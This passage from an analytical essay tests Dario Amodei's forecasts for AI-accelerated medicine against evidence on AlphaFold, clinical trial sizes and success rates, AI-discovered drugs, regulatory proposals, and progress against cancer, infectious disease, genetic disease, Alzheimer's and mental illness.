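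AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect on which topics scientists study. Sun and colleagues found that the share of structural projects devoted to novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. Among papers that use structural information, research on understudied human genes also rose by 29% relative to 2020. They attribute the difference to where a tool helps most. If it raises the chance of success from 60% to 70% on a familiar protein but from 5% to 20% on an obscure one, more scientists will find the obscure one worth trying. A tool that works well only where data are plentiful draws scientists toward familiar topics instead.

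Researchers have reason to be careful with striking figures in this field. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported in a paper that AI had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. The paper attracted wide attention, and *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), an essay from Google DeepMind, linked to it. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

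### Mathematics and fields that must wait

In mathematics, AI has already done far more than save time. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

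Those checks settled whether the theorem was true. A biologist with an equally good idea about cancer would have to test it in cells first, and a positive result would only justify the next experiment. Mistakes are also harder to notice in biology. Lean rejects a proof with a faulty step, but an agent that takes coordinates from the wrong version of a genome can produce a plausible but meaningless answer, as Anthropic's *Agents in biology* points out.

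AlphaFold succeeded in a part of biology that was unusually like mathematics. The question was precise, a contest scored every method, and researchers had already determined many protein structures by experiment. AI could make similar advances elsewhere in biology if researchers built comparable datasets, but for many diseases that would take years of new experiments.

Amdahl's law also limits what a tool like AlphaFold can do alone. If a new drug takes 12 years to develop and finding the protein's structure takes one of them, an instant prediction speeds up development by only 9%. Amodei can fairly reply that AlphaFold was never meant to do the other 11 years' work, which a virtual biologist would do. AlphaFold therefore offers little direct support for a tenfold speed-up, but it doesn't refute the forecast either.

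The newly revealed proteins may still lead to drugs. Hill and Stein found that by 2024, research on how these proteins relate to disease was growing much faster than research on proteins whose structures were already known. If not knowing how the new proteins relate to disease has held drug developers back, they should start testing more candidate drugs on them over the next few years.

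## Clinical trials and drug approval

Most of a drug's development comes after it has been shown to attach to the right protein in a dish. Its developer tests it in cells and animals for benefit and harm, then asks a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to try it in people. Human trials have three phases, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the FDA's figures for each.

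| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the shares in the last column gives a drug entering phase 1 a 6 or 7% chance of getting through phase 3. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review, gives a higher chance of approval, about 10%. The table's phase 3 figure probably explains the gap. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to speed up trials, cites an average phase 3 success rate of 57.8% in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Cancer drugs may do worse. *Big Data and Artificial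 Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a success rate below 5% and an average of 10.8 years for the three phases.

A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from first idea to approval. Estimates of the cost range from $318 million to $2.8 billion, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, and about three-quarters of the money goes to drugs that fail.

In June 2026, Amodei said drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. At that pace, a drug that entered trials on the day powerful AI arrived would be in the pipeline for most of his 5-to-10-year forecast period. If it failed, there would be no time to learn from the failure and try again. The forecast therefore depends on much faster trials, a much higher success rate, or both.

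### Choosing better candidates

The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has halved roughly every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling Moore's name backwards. Over the same decades, researchers learned to make and screen candidate drugs far faster, so a shortage of candidates can't be the main problem. Stricter regulation and competition from good, cheap older drugs may explain part of the decline.

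Another likely cause is poor predictive validity, which is how well a laboratory or animal model forecasts what a drug will do in people. Suppose a model gives each candidate a score, and that the scores have a correlation *r* with how well the drugs work in patients. If both follow a bell curve and a company picks the top scorer out of *N* candidates, then on average

benefit of the chosen drug = *r* × *m*(*N*)

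where *m*(*N*) is the average height of the best of *N* scores. It rises slowly, from 2.5 standard deviations for 100 candidates to 3.9 for 10,000. The table gives the benefit in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Candidates screened | Weak model (*r* = 0.3) | Better model (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.93 |

A company that screens drugs with a weak model can gain less by screening a hundred times as many than by switching to a better model. AI that only increased the number of candidate drugs would therefore do little for patients, and would send more weak drugs into a crowded trial system.

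Osteoporosis shows how much a good animal model can help drug development. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that of women after menopause, and drugs that protect the rats' bones tend to protect women's too. Teslo reports that 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed.

Amodei hopes that AI will develop better cell and animal models, or simulations, and so reduce the number of attempts needed in people. This is probably the best way he suggests to speed up medicine. Teslo objects that AI needs a lot of high-quality human data to predict what will happen in people, and those data come from trials. She therefore wants many more small, early trials, run mainly to learn how drugs behave in the body.

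### Weak drugs and large trials

Amodei argues that much, but not all, of the slowness of clinical trials comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. He writes that the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects. Detecting such a small benefit takes a large trial.

Statisticians measure this with the effect size, *d*: the difference between the average results of the treated and untreated groups, divided by the standard deviation among patients. Trials commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To meet both standards, the true difference must be about 2.8 times its own standard error. With *n* patients in each group, the standard error is √(2/*n*) standard deviations, so *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*). Rearranging gives

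*n* ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. The last two columns of the table assume that hospitals recruit 20 patients a month and follow the last one for a year.

| Effect size | Patients per group | Months to recruit both groups | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 157 | 169 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 39 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 2.5 | 14.5 |

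Amodei is right that weak drugs need much larger trials. Raising the effect size from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the number of patients needed by a factor of 16, but it makes this trial only 3.5 times as fast, because it still needs a year of follow-up.

Follow-up takes much longer in some diseases. Phase 3 osteoporosis trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers must wait for enough people to break a bone. If 1% of untreated patients broke a hip each year, a placebo group of 100 would have about one broken hip a year, so even a perfect drug would have almost no hip fractures to prevent in a group that size. Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drugs left in late-stage development, even though the disease has an excellent rat model.

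Safety testing also requires many patients. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that treats 25 people has about a 2.5% chance of including anyone the drug harms. Researchers would have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Some harms appear only after years of use. Meanwhile, the company has to show that its factory can make every batch to the same standard, and it has to store the drug to learn how long it keeps.

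Even a small trial needs hospitals, contracts, ethics approval and willing patients, and a rare disease may have few patients to recruit. In his February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might take one year. Teslo replied that he had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. This is a little unfair, because researchers can test a more effective drug in a smaller trial, and they sometimes stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. But her point holds for diseases that progress slowly and for rare side effects.

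### The COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei's main precedent is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people in their main trial. By the time of the main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group had fallen ill with COVID-19, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases.

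The trial was very large even though the vaccine worked extremely well. Fewer than 1% of the placebo group fell ill, so the difference between the groups was only 0.7 percentage points. That is an effect size of about 0.11, for which the formula above gives a sample of about 1,300 people per group. The companies enrolled more than 15 times as many, which let cases build up quickly and made less common side effects more likely to appear.

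Much of the speed had other causes. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could build up manufacturing during the trials. Companies overlapped trial phases normally run in sequence, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. The virus was spreading so fast that a large trial could collect enough cases within months. Researchers could also draw on decades of work on mRNA. The FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine for emergency use in December 2020 and fully approved it in August 2021.

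Money and overlapping phases could speed up other trials too, if somebody accepted the risk of paying for factories that might never be used. But Alzheimer's trials would still take longer than vaccine trials in a pandemic, because the disease progresses more slowly than a pandemic spreads.

A two-month approval would have required a different kind of evidence, because the Pfizer vaccine's two doses were three weeks apart and the FDA wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the participants. Regulators could have relied on small early trials, or allowed researchers to infect vaccinated volunteers deliberately. Either choice might have saved many lives because the vaccine worked, but regulators would have had to decide before they knew it did.

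### AI-designed drugs in people

According to AIAIAI.FYI, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026. "AI-discovered" is a loose label, since AI may have chosen the target, designed the molecule or found a new use for an old drug.

The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis. The biotechnology company Nimbus discovered it using physics simulations and machine learning, and Takeda now owns it. In a head-to-head phase 3 trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for deucravacitinib, an existing pill that acts on the same protein. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the gap to zasocitinib's more selective and longer-lasting action in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026). The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's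 *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Zasocitinib is also a test of Amodei's argument about weak drugs. A trial would need only about 55 patients per group to detect a gap that large, yet Takeda has reported results from nearly 3,000. Most of them must have been included for other purposes, such as checking safety and showing that the drug works in different kinds of patient.

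Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a purer case of AI design, because the company used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Insilico went from target to preclinical candidate in about 18 months, then tested the drug on 78 healthy people in phase 1.

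In the phase 2a trial, researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The trial's main aim was to test safety. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports side effects of some kind in 72 to 83% of treated patients and 71% of those on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

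The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo. That is a gap of about 119 ml, with a margin of error of roughly 125 ml based on the published figures, so chance could explain it. If the gap is real, the effect size is about 0.6, and by the formula a trial would need around 44 patients per group, more than twice as many as this one had. Picking out the best of three doses also tends to make a drug look more effective than it is.

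Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient in its phase 3 trial. The trial will involve about 320 patients in China, each taking the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, so no patient can finish before September 2027. If half of them receive the placebo, the trial can reliably detect an effect about half as large as the one in phase 2a. Insilico calls this the first phase 3 trial of a generative-AI drug, but whether it is depends on the definition. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) notes that Generate:Biomedicines began a phase 3 trial of an AI-engineered asthma antibody in December 2025.

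Several other candidates have failed, and some are still in trials.

| Drug and company | Condition | What happened | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB-0895 (Generate:Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Lasted long in the body in phase 1 | In phase 3, with about 1,600 patients planned |
| REC-4881 (Recursion) | Inherited bowel polyps | Median 43% fall in polyps over three months | Trial due to finish in 2027 |
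| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | An early sign of benefit did not last | Dropped in May 2025 |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | A blood marker of nerve damage rose when it should have fallen | Failed after an early trial |
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | No clear effect on itch or inflammation | Failed in 2023 |
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | First AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in 2020 | Abandoned in 2022 |

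The label is applied loosely. Recursion's REC-4881, for example, is an existing drug that the company licensed from Takeda after AI suggested a new use for it, according to PharmaVoice.

Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company that grew out of work on AlphaFold, has raised billions of dollars but has produced little clinical evidence. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, reports that the company received the two largest investments in biotechnology in 2026, $2.1 billion in May and $5 billion in November. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, first expected trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026. In its November announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported good preclinical results in cancer and immune diseases but still described its first drugs as on their way to trials.

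In phase 1 trials, 80 to 90% of AI-discovered drugs have succeeded, compared with a historical 40 to 65%. In phase 2, the rate falls to about 40%, close to the historical average. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while phase 2 tests whether acting on its target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets these results as evidence that AI designs better molecules but does not yet choose better targets.

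A less favourable explanation is that most AI programmes have worked on familiar biology, where safety problems are less likely. The phase 2 sample is also too small to distinguish a success rate of 40% from one of 60%. A count presented at a cancer conference in 2026 found that only eight of the 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered trials had completed phase 2.

Raising the phase 1 success rate from 65% to 90% would lift a drug's overall chance of approval from 10% to about 14% if success rates in later phases stayed the same. Insilico's developers write in *AI Meets IPF* that they now choose a clinical candidate in 13 months on average, compared with two and a half to four years for the industry. That saves perhaps a year and a half to three years of a process that takes 10 to 15 years. ProMarket argues that AI has cut costs only in the part of development that was already cheap.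 Amodei's virtual biologist would also work on the expensive part, by finding out what causes a disease, but these drugs offer little evidence yet that AI can do that.

### Proposals for faster approval

Amodei's June 2026 proposals respond to his fear that AI will overload an approval system that assumes most drugs fail. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulation or analysis in place of slow experiments, so that they can adopt the new methods as soon as these work. His examples include replacing toxicity tests in animals, predicting how the body will process a drug, and choosing doses. He also wants quicker ways to approve treatments that work very well "out of the blue", without letting through "a crop of snake-oil drugs".

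The FDA has moved in this direction. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs and some others, and to replace it with methods that include AI models of toxicity. Two months later it introduced vouchers for selected companies, promising them a decision within one or two months of applying instead of the usual 10 to 12. A voucher can save at most about ten months of a seven-to-eight-year process. Replacing animal tests may also save time, but companies must still run the human trials afterward.

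Amodei also proposes synthetic control arms, in which researchers compare treated patients with records of earlier patients and recruit fewer people for a placebo group. If researchers knew exactly how untreated patients would fare, they would need only a quarter as many people in total. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, that means about 200 patients instead of 780. But earlier patients may have been sicker or had worse care, and recruiting more people does not remove the resulting bias. A bias of 0.1 standard deviations would account for half of an apparent effect of 0.2, but only an eighth of an apparent effect of 0.8. The method is therefore most reliable for drugs with large effects, whose trials are already small.

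Surrogate endpoints could save much more time. These are quick measurements, such as bone density, that stand in for slow outcomes, such as fractures. They also attract investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found 112% more private research investment in blood cancers, where the FDA usually accepts surrogates, than in solid tumours, where it accepts them about half the time. She and Amodei both want more surrogates, but she expects institutions to be the main obstacle. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials, largely because companies held the data separately and nobody had much reason to pay for a measure that everyone could use. Teslo would also copy Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator has been notified. Industry leaders told her this is about twice as fast as the American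 system.

The main objection is that weak surrogates have led the FDA to approve ineffective drugs. In 2011 it approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent harm from premature birth, because the drug reduced the number of births before 37 weeks. A larger trial later found that Makena neither prevented early births nor helped babies, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. In *JAMA* in 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported on 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier, usually on the basis of surrogates. Later trials had shown a benefit to patients in only 20 of them. The drugs may work for some of the other 26 uses, but patients had been taking them for years without good evidence of a benefit.

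AI could make this problem worse. A surrogate is another model of what happens to patients, so the earlier formula applies. If AI picks the best of 10,000 drugs by their effect on a blood marker that has a correlation of 0.3 with survival, the chosen drug will be 3.9 standard deviations better than average on the marker but only about 1.2 better on survival. This gap widens as AI searches through more drugs. Regulators could still approve such a drug early, as long as they required a survival trial afterwards and withdrew the drug promptly if it failed.

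## Forecasts for infectious disease, cancer and mental illness

For most of the diseases on his list, Amodei points to past progress and assumes that AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of it early. These forecasts depend on how fast that progress has been and whether it would continue until the disease was nearly gone. The cancer forecast is the easiest to check because he gives numbers.

### Cancer

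Amodei writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for the last few decades, so human scientists are already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. He thinks that with AI, both deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more.

A death rate that falls by 2% a year falls by about 87% over a century (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), which fits Amodei's phrase "most cancer". A 95% cut would take about 148 years at the same pace, well beyond the 50 to 100 years of progress he expects AI to compress.

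The American cancer death rate has fallen more slowly than Amodei says. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it fell by 34% between 1991 and 2023, and by 1.5% a year from 2001. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* (2025) forecasts that the age-adjusted global rate will fall by only 5.6% between 2024 and 2050. The table shows where each rate of decline would lead.

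| Pace of decline in the death rate | Fall per year | Cut after 100 years | Years to a 95% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's figure | 2% | 87% | 148 |
| All cancers, United States, 2001–2023 | 1.5% | 78% | 198 |
| Lung cancer, United States, 2013–2023 | 4.1% | 98% | 72 |
| Melanoma, United States, 2013–2017 | 5.9% | Over 99% | 49 |
| All cancers, world forecast, 2024–2050 | 0.2% | 20% | About 1,350 |

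Part of the American decline in cancer deaths came from a drop in smoking that cannot happen again. The share of adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023, and the death rate from lung cancer among men has fallen by 62% since 1990. But treatment has also improved, and five-year survival for cancers that have spread to distant parts of the body rose from 17% in the mid-1990s to 35% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021.

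To cut cancer deaths by 95% in ten years, AI would have to lower the death rate by 26% every year. The death rate from melanoma, a skin cancer, had barely changed for two decades when new drugs for advanced cases arrived. It then fell by almost 6% a year for four years, but after 2017 the decline slowed to 1.2% a year. This supports Amodei's view that a few discoveries drive much of medical progress, but the new drugs soon delivered most of their benefit. A 95% cut would need many such discoveries, across many kinds of cancer.

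According to Siegel and colleagues, the American rate of new cancer cases rose by 0.2% a year between 2012 and 2022, with no change among men and a rise of 0.4% a year among women. A century at that pace would leave the overall rate 22% higher. Amodei's forecast that new cases will fall therefore doesn't extend an existing trend. Better treatment would not reduce new cases, since it saves people who already have cancer. Earlier detection can raise the number of recorded cases, which jumped among men when doctors began widespread blood testing for prostate cancer in the early 1990s.

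Preventing cancer often depends on behaviour. Smoking will account for about 183,000 of the 626,000 cancer deaths expected in the United States in 2026. Vaccination against human papillomavirus can nearly eliminate cervical cancer, yet the disease is more than twice as common in some states as in others. A better cancer drug would not prevent cases, but AI might help to do so by finding a better treatment for nicotine addiction.

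### Why tumours survive treatment

Amodei expects cancer to be the hardest of these diseases to eliminate, because it is varied and adaptable. A tumour is a population of cells that evolves. Its cells make mistakes when they copy their DNA, so a pea-sized tumour of about a billion cells contains many slightly different kinds.

Suppose one cell in ten million in a billion-cell tumour has a mutation that protects it from a certain drug. The drug would kill almost the whole tumour but leave about 100 resistant cells, which could grow into a new tumour that the drug could not kill. If resistance to a second drug needed a different, equally rare mutation, only one cell in 100 trillion would have both, and the original tumour would probably contain no such cell. This is why doctors combine drugs. However, one mutation sometimes protects against several drugs, and side effects limit how many a patient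 can take.

Two people with lung cancer may have tumours driven by different mutations, so a drug that works for one may do nothing for the other. Amodei wants AI to fit each treatment to the genome of the individual tumour. Doctors can already do this, but it takes a great deal of expert time.

The best recent evidence for this approach comes from intismeran, an mRNA treatment from Merck and Moderna. The companies read the DNA of a patient's tumour, pick out mutated proteins that the immune system might recognise, and make mRNA with instructions for producing them. In October 2026 they presented a phase 3 trial in patients who joined after surgeons had completely removed their melanoma. Steinzor (2026) reports in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* that adding intismeran to the standard drug pembrolizumab cut the risk of recurrence or death by 42%.

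After two years, 82.2% of patients on the combination were alive and free of melanoma, compared with 70.0% on pembrolizumab alone, according to EconoTimes' *INTerpath-001 Results Show 42% Lower Risk of Melanoma Recurrence or Death* (2026). For every 100 people treated, adding intismeran prevented about 12 recurrences or deaths, but about 18 still occurred. That is a large gain for a cancer treatment, though far from 95%. German specialists quoted in Eigentler, Ugurel and colleagues (2026), *mRNA-Impfung verringert Rückfallrisiko bei Hautkrebs*, caution that only data on overall survival will show whether intismeran transforms treatment.

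Amodei is perhaps even more excited about drugs that treat cancer at its earliest stage. There is good reason for this, because smaller tumours are less likely to contain drug-resistant cells. In the example above, a tumour of a million cells would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. But doctors have to find tumours that small, or give the drug to healthy people, who would tolerate few side effects.

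A British trial shows how difficult early detection is. NHS-Galleri tested a yearly blood test for a signal shared by many types of cancer. It enrolled 142,942 people aged 50 to 79 who had no symptoms, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (2026). Doctors diagnosed fewer stage IV cancers, the most advanced kind, in the people who had the test. But the trial did not achieve its main goal, which was to reduce stage III and IV cancers combined. Cancer stage is also only a surrogate endpoint, a substitute for measuring deaths, so even a success would not have shown how many lives the test saved.

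### Infectious disease

Amodei forecasts reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease. The word "natural" excludes engineered germs, which he discusses elsewhere as a danger of AI. He reasons that because medicine made enormous advances against infection in the twentieth century, it is not radical to expect a compressed twenty-first to "finish the job". This extrapolation is reasonable for many diseases, but the remaining ones include those that the last century's methods failed to control.

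Amodei thinks mRNA points the way to "vaccines for anything". Older vaccines often require a manufacturer to grow each virus or protein separately. To make a new mRNA vaccine, the manufacturer changes the sequence and keeps most of the process the same. Moderna settled on the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020.

Vaccine designers still have to know which protein to show the immune system. This is easy for measles, because people who recover are immune for life and a vaccine only has to imitate the infection. The immune system almost never clears HIV on its own, so designers have no natural recovery to copy. HIV also mutates very fast. An untreated patient produces roughly ten billion new viruses a day, and about a third of them contain a copying error. The genome has about 9,700 letters, which allows about 29,000 one-letter changes,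 and each one appears many times a day.

Researchers hope to overcome this with a series of different vaccines, each training immune cells a little further towards making antibodies that work against many strains. In a small trial published in 2022, the first vaccine in one such series produced the desired early cells in 35 of 36 people. AI could help design the later vaccines, but researchers need to see how people respond to each one before they can settle on the next. Other pathogens pose different problems. The malaria parasite has more than 5,000 genes and displays different proteins at different stages of its life, while the bacterium that causes tuberculosis hides inside immune cells.

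Amodei names drug resistance as the exception. Bacteria in hospitals are constantly exposed to antibiotics, and the survivors multiply, as resistant cells do in a tumour. Bacteria can also infect other patients and pass resistance genes to other bacterial species. Resistant infections directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths worldwide in 2019.

AI can search for new antibiotics faster than people can, but companies also need a financial incentive to develop them. Doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria do not become resistant to it, so it sells poorly. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Governments could pay companies for keeping such drugs available, regardless of how much doctors used, but they would still have to make that spending decision themselves, even with more powerful AI.

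### Politics and vaccines

Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of putting inventions to use. Developing drugs is cumbersome, he writes, but people generally use them once they exist. Events since 2025 have made vaccines a weaker example.

In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services began to wind down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, its agency for preparing for health emergencies (HHS, 2025). It cancelled or cut back 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists among them a Moderna vaccine against H5N1 bird flu, and proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi that the department had not yet funded. In May the department had already revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

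The department said mRNA vaccines do not work against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. This is hard to reconcile with the Pfizer trial, in which the vaccine prevented about 95% of COVID-19 cases. A fairer criticism is that protection against infection later faded as immunity waned and the virus changed. *RFK Jr. Cancels $500M in mRNA Vaccine Research Projects* (Edwards, 2025) reports that many health officials expect the cuts to slow the response to the next pandemic.

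The cuts did not end mRNA research. BioPharm International's *Reaction and Fallout as HHS ‘Winds Down’ mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025) notes that the department's other uses of the technology could continue, and companies and other governments can fund their own work. But mRNA, which Amodei used to show where medicine was heading, lost a major funder within a year of his essay, for reasons that had little to do with a shortage of good ideas.

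Even an excellent vaccine can't stop a disease from spreading if too many people refuse it. Two doses of the measles vaccine are about 97% effective, and a vaccine has been available since 1963, yet the United States recorded more than 2,000 cases in 2025, the most since 1992. One person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. To stop the spread, at least 14 of those 15, or 93%, must be immune, which requires vaccinating about 96% of people with the present vaccine. A perfect vaccine would lower that only to 93%, so better science would make little difference where a tenth of parents refuse.

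### Genetic disease and Alzheimer's

Amodei expects embryo screening to prevent most genetic disease, and a safer, more reliable successor to CRISPR to cure most of it in living people. Gene editing has already worked for some conditions. In late 2023 regulators in Britain and the United States approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. Doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them in a laboratory, and return them after chemotherapy has cleared the old ones. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe attack.

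In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a mutation that prevented his liver from clearing ammonia. They used a gene editor designed for that mutation, which the team made in about six months. After treatment he could eat more protein and take less medication, though it was too early to call him cured. AI could plausibly make such designs routine, which matters because there are thousands of genetic diseases and many have only a few patients.

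Getting the editor to the right cells is harder. Doctors can take blood cells out of the body, and the fatty particles that carry gene editors naturally collect in the liver, but muscle and brain are much harder to reach. So Amodei says that diseases affecting a large fraction of the body's cells may be the last to disappear. Embryo screening avoids this problem, but it requires IVF, which accounts for only about 3% of American births. For screening to prevent most genetic disease, health services would have to find at-risk couples before they conceived, and many more of those couples would have to choose IVF.

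Amodei forecasts that Alzheimer's disease will be preventable, perhaps with a fairly simple treatment once scientists know the cause, but he thinks existing damage may be very hard to reverse. The leading suspected cause has long been beta-amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in the brain, and researchers have recently tested this idea with drugs that remove amyloid. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, the drug lecanemab removed much of it. Over 18 months, patients who took lecanemab got worse by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 points on placebo. That decline is 27% slower, but families might not notice a difference of 0.45 points. Brain scans showed swelling in about one in eight treated patients.

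Amyloid therefore seems to contribute to the disease, but it is probably not the whole cause, or else treatment began too late. To find out which, researchers have to treat people before they have symptoms and then wait. In one such trial, which followed 1,169 people for about four and a half years, the drug solanezumab did not slow their decline. The result did not settle the question because solanezumab, unlike lecanemab, does not clear amyloid clumps.

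Amodei argues that Alzheimer's is the kind of problem that better measurement could solve. In May 2025 the FDA cleared a blood test that helps detect amyloid, which makes it cheaper to find suitable people for prevention trials. But such tests cannot show whether someone will stay well for the next decade.

### Four routes to treating mental illness

Amodei thinks most mental illness can probably be cured, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder. He guesses that human scientists would achieve this within a century even without AI. He cites no trend comparable to the falling cancer death rate to support that guess, and says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease.

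Some people with more experience of psychiatry are less hopeful. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel led the US National Institute of Mental Health for 13 years and steered it towards neuroscience and genetics. In 2017 he told *Wired* that this had cost perhaps $20 billion and produced many impressive papers, but he did not think it had reduced suicide or improved recovery. Amodei could answer that the research was too slow and its tools too crude, which he expects AI to change by four routes.

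Molecular biology, chemistry and genetics would produce new drugs for mental illness, much as in the rest of medicine. A 2022 study compared the DNA of about 77,000 people who have schizophrenia with that of people who don't, and found 287 regions of the genome linked to the disease. Most of them change the risk only slightly, so there is no single fault to repair. Amodei hopes embryo screening could still prevent much mental illness, though he warns that parents might unknowingly select against good traits that share the same genes. Drug developers also lack good animal models. No test can show whether a mouse hears voices, and one common test for antidepressants measures how long a mouse swims in a beaker before it stops and floats.

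Fine-grained measurement and intervention would let doctors see and change what individual neurons or circuits are doing. Optogenetics does this in animals, but scientists must insert a gene into the neurons and get light to them. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so an implant with 1,000 electrodes has one for every 86 million. Less precise methods have had mixed results. In a trial published in 2017, surgeons implanted electrodes in 90 people with severe depression and switched the current on in only some of them. After six months, 20% of those receiving stimulation had improved substantially, compared with 17% of the others. Many patients improved over the following years, but by then everyone was receiving stimulation, so the trial could not show whether it was the cause.

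Advanced computational neuroscience would look for the causes of conditions such as psychosis in the behaviour of whole networks of neurons. Amodei hopes that research on AI itself will help. Interpretability researchers, who study how artificial neural networks turn inputs into outputs, can record every artificial neuron, switch any of them off and repeat the test exactly, none of which is possible in a living brain. Amodei points out that neuroscientists have found in mice a mechanism that interpretability researchers first discovered in an AI system. He also thinks neuroscientists should pay more attention to what a brain is trained to do and less to the details of the resulting computations, because simple goals and a lot of data can produce very complex behaviour in AI.

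A shared mechanism in vision is encouraging, but it falls far short of explaining schizophrenia. In 2017, neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested their field's methods on an old computer chip running games such as *Donkey Kong*. They had complete data on the chip, and the methods found many patterns, but these did not reveal how the chip worked. More data alone may therefore not be enough. The result arguably also supports Amodei's case, since it suggests that neuroscience needs better ideas, which powerful AI might supply.

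The last route, behavioural treatment, includes talking therapies and an "AI coach" that would help people become more effective. It needs no new biology, and researchers have already tested it in patients.

### Therapy from a chatbot

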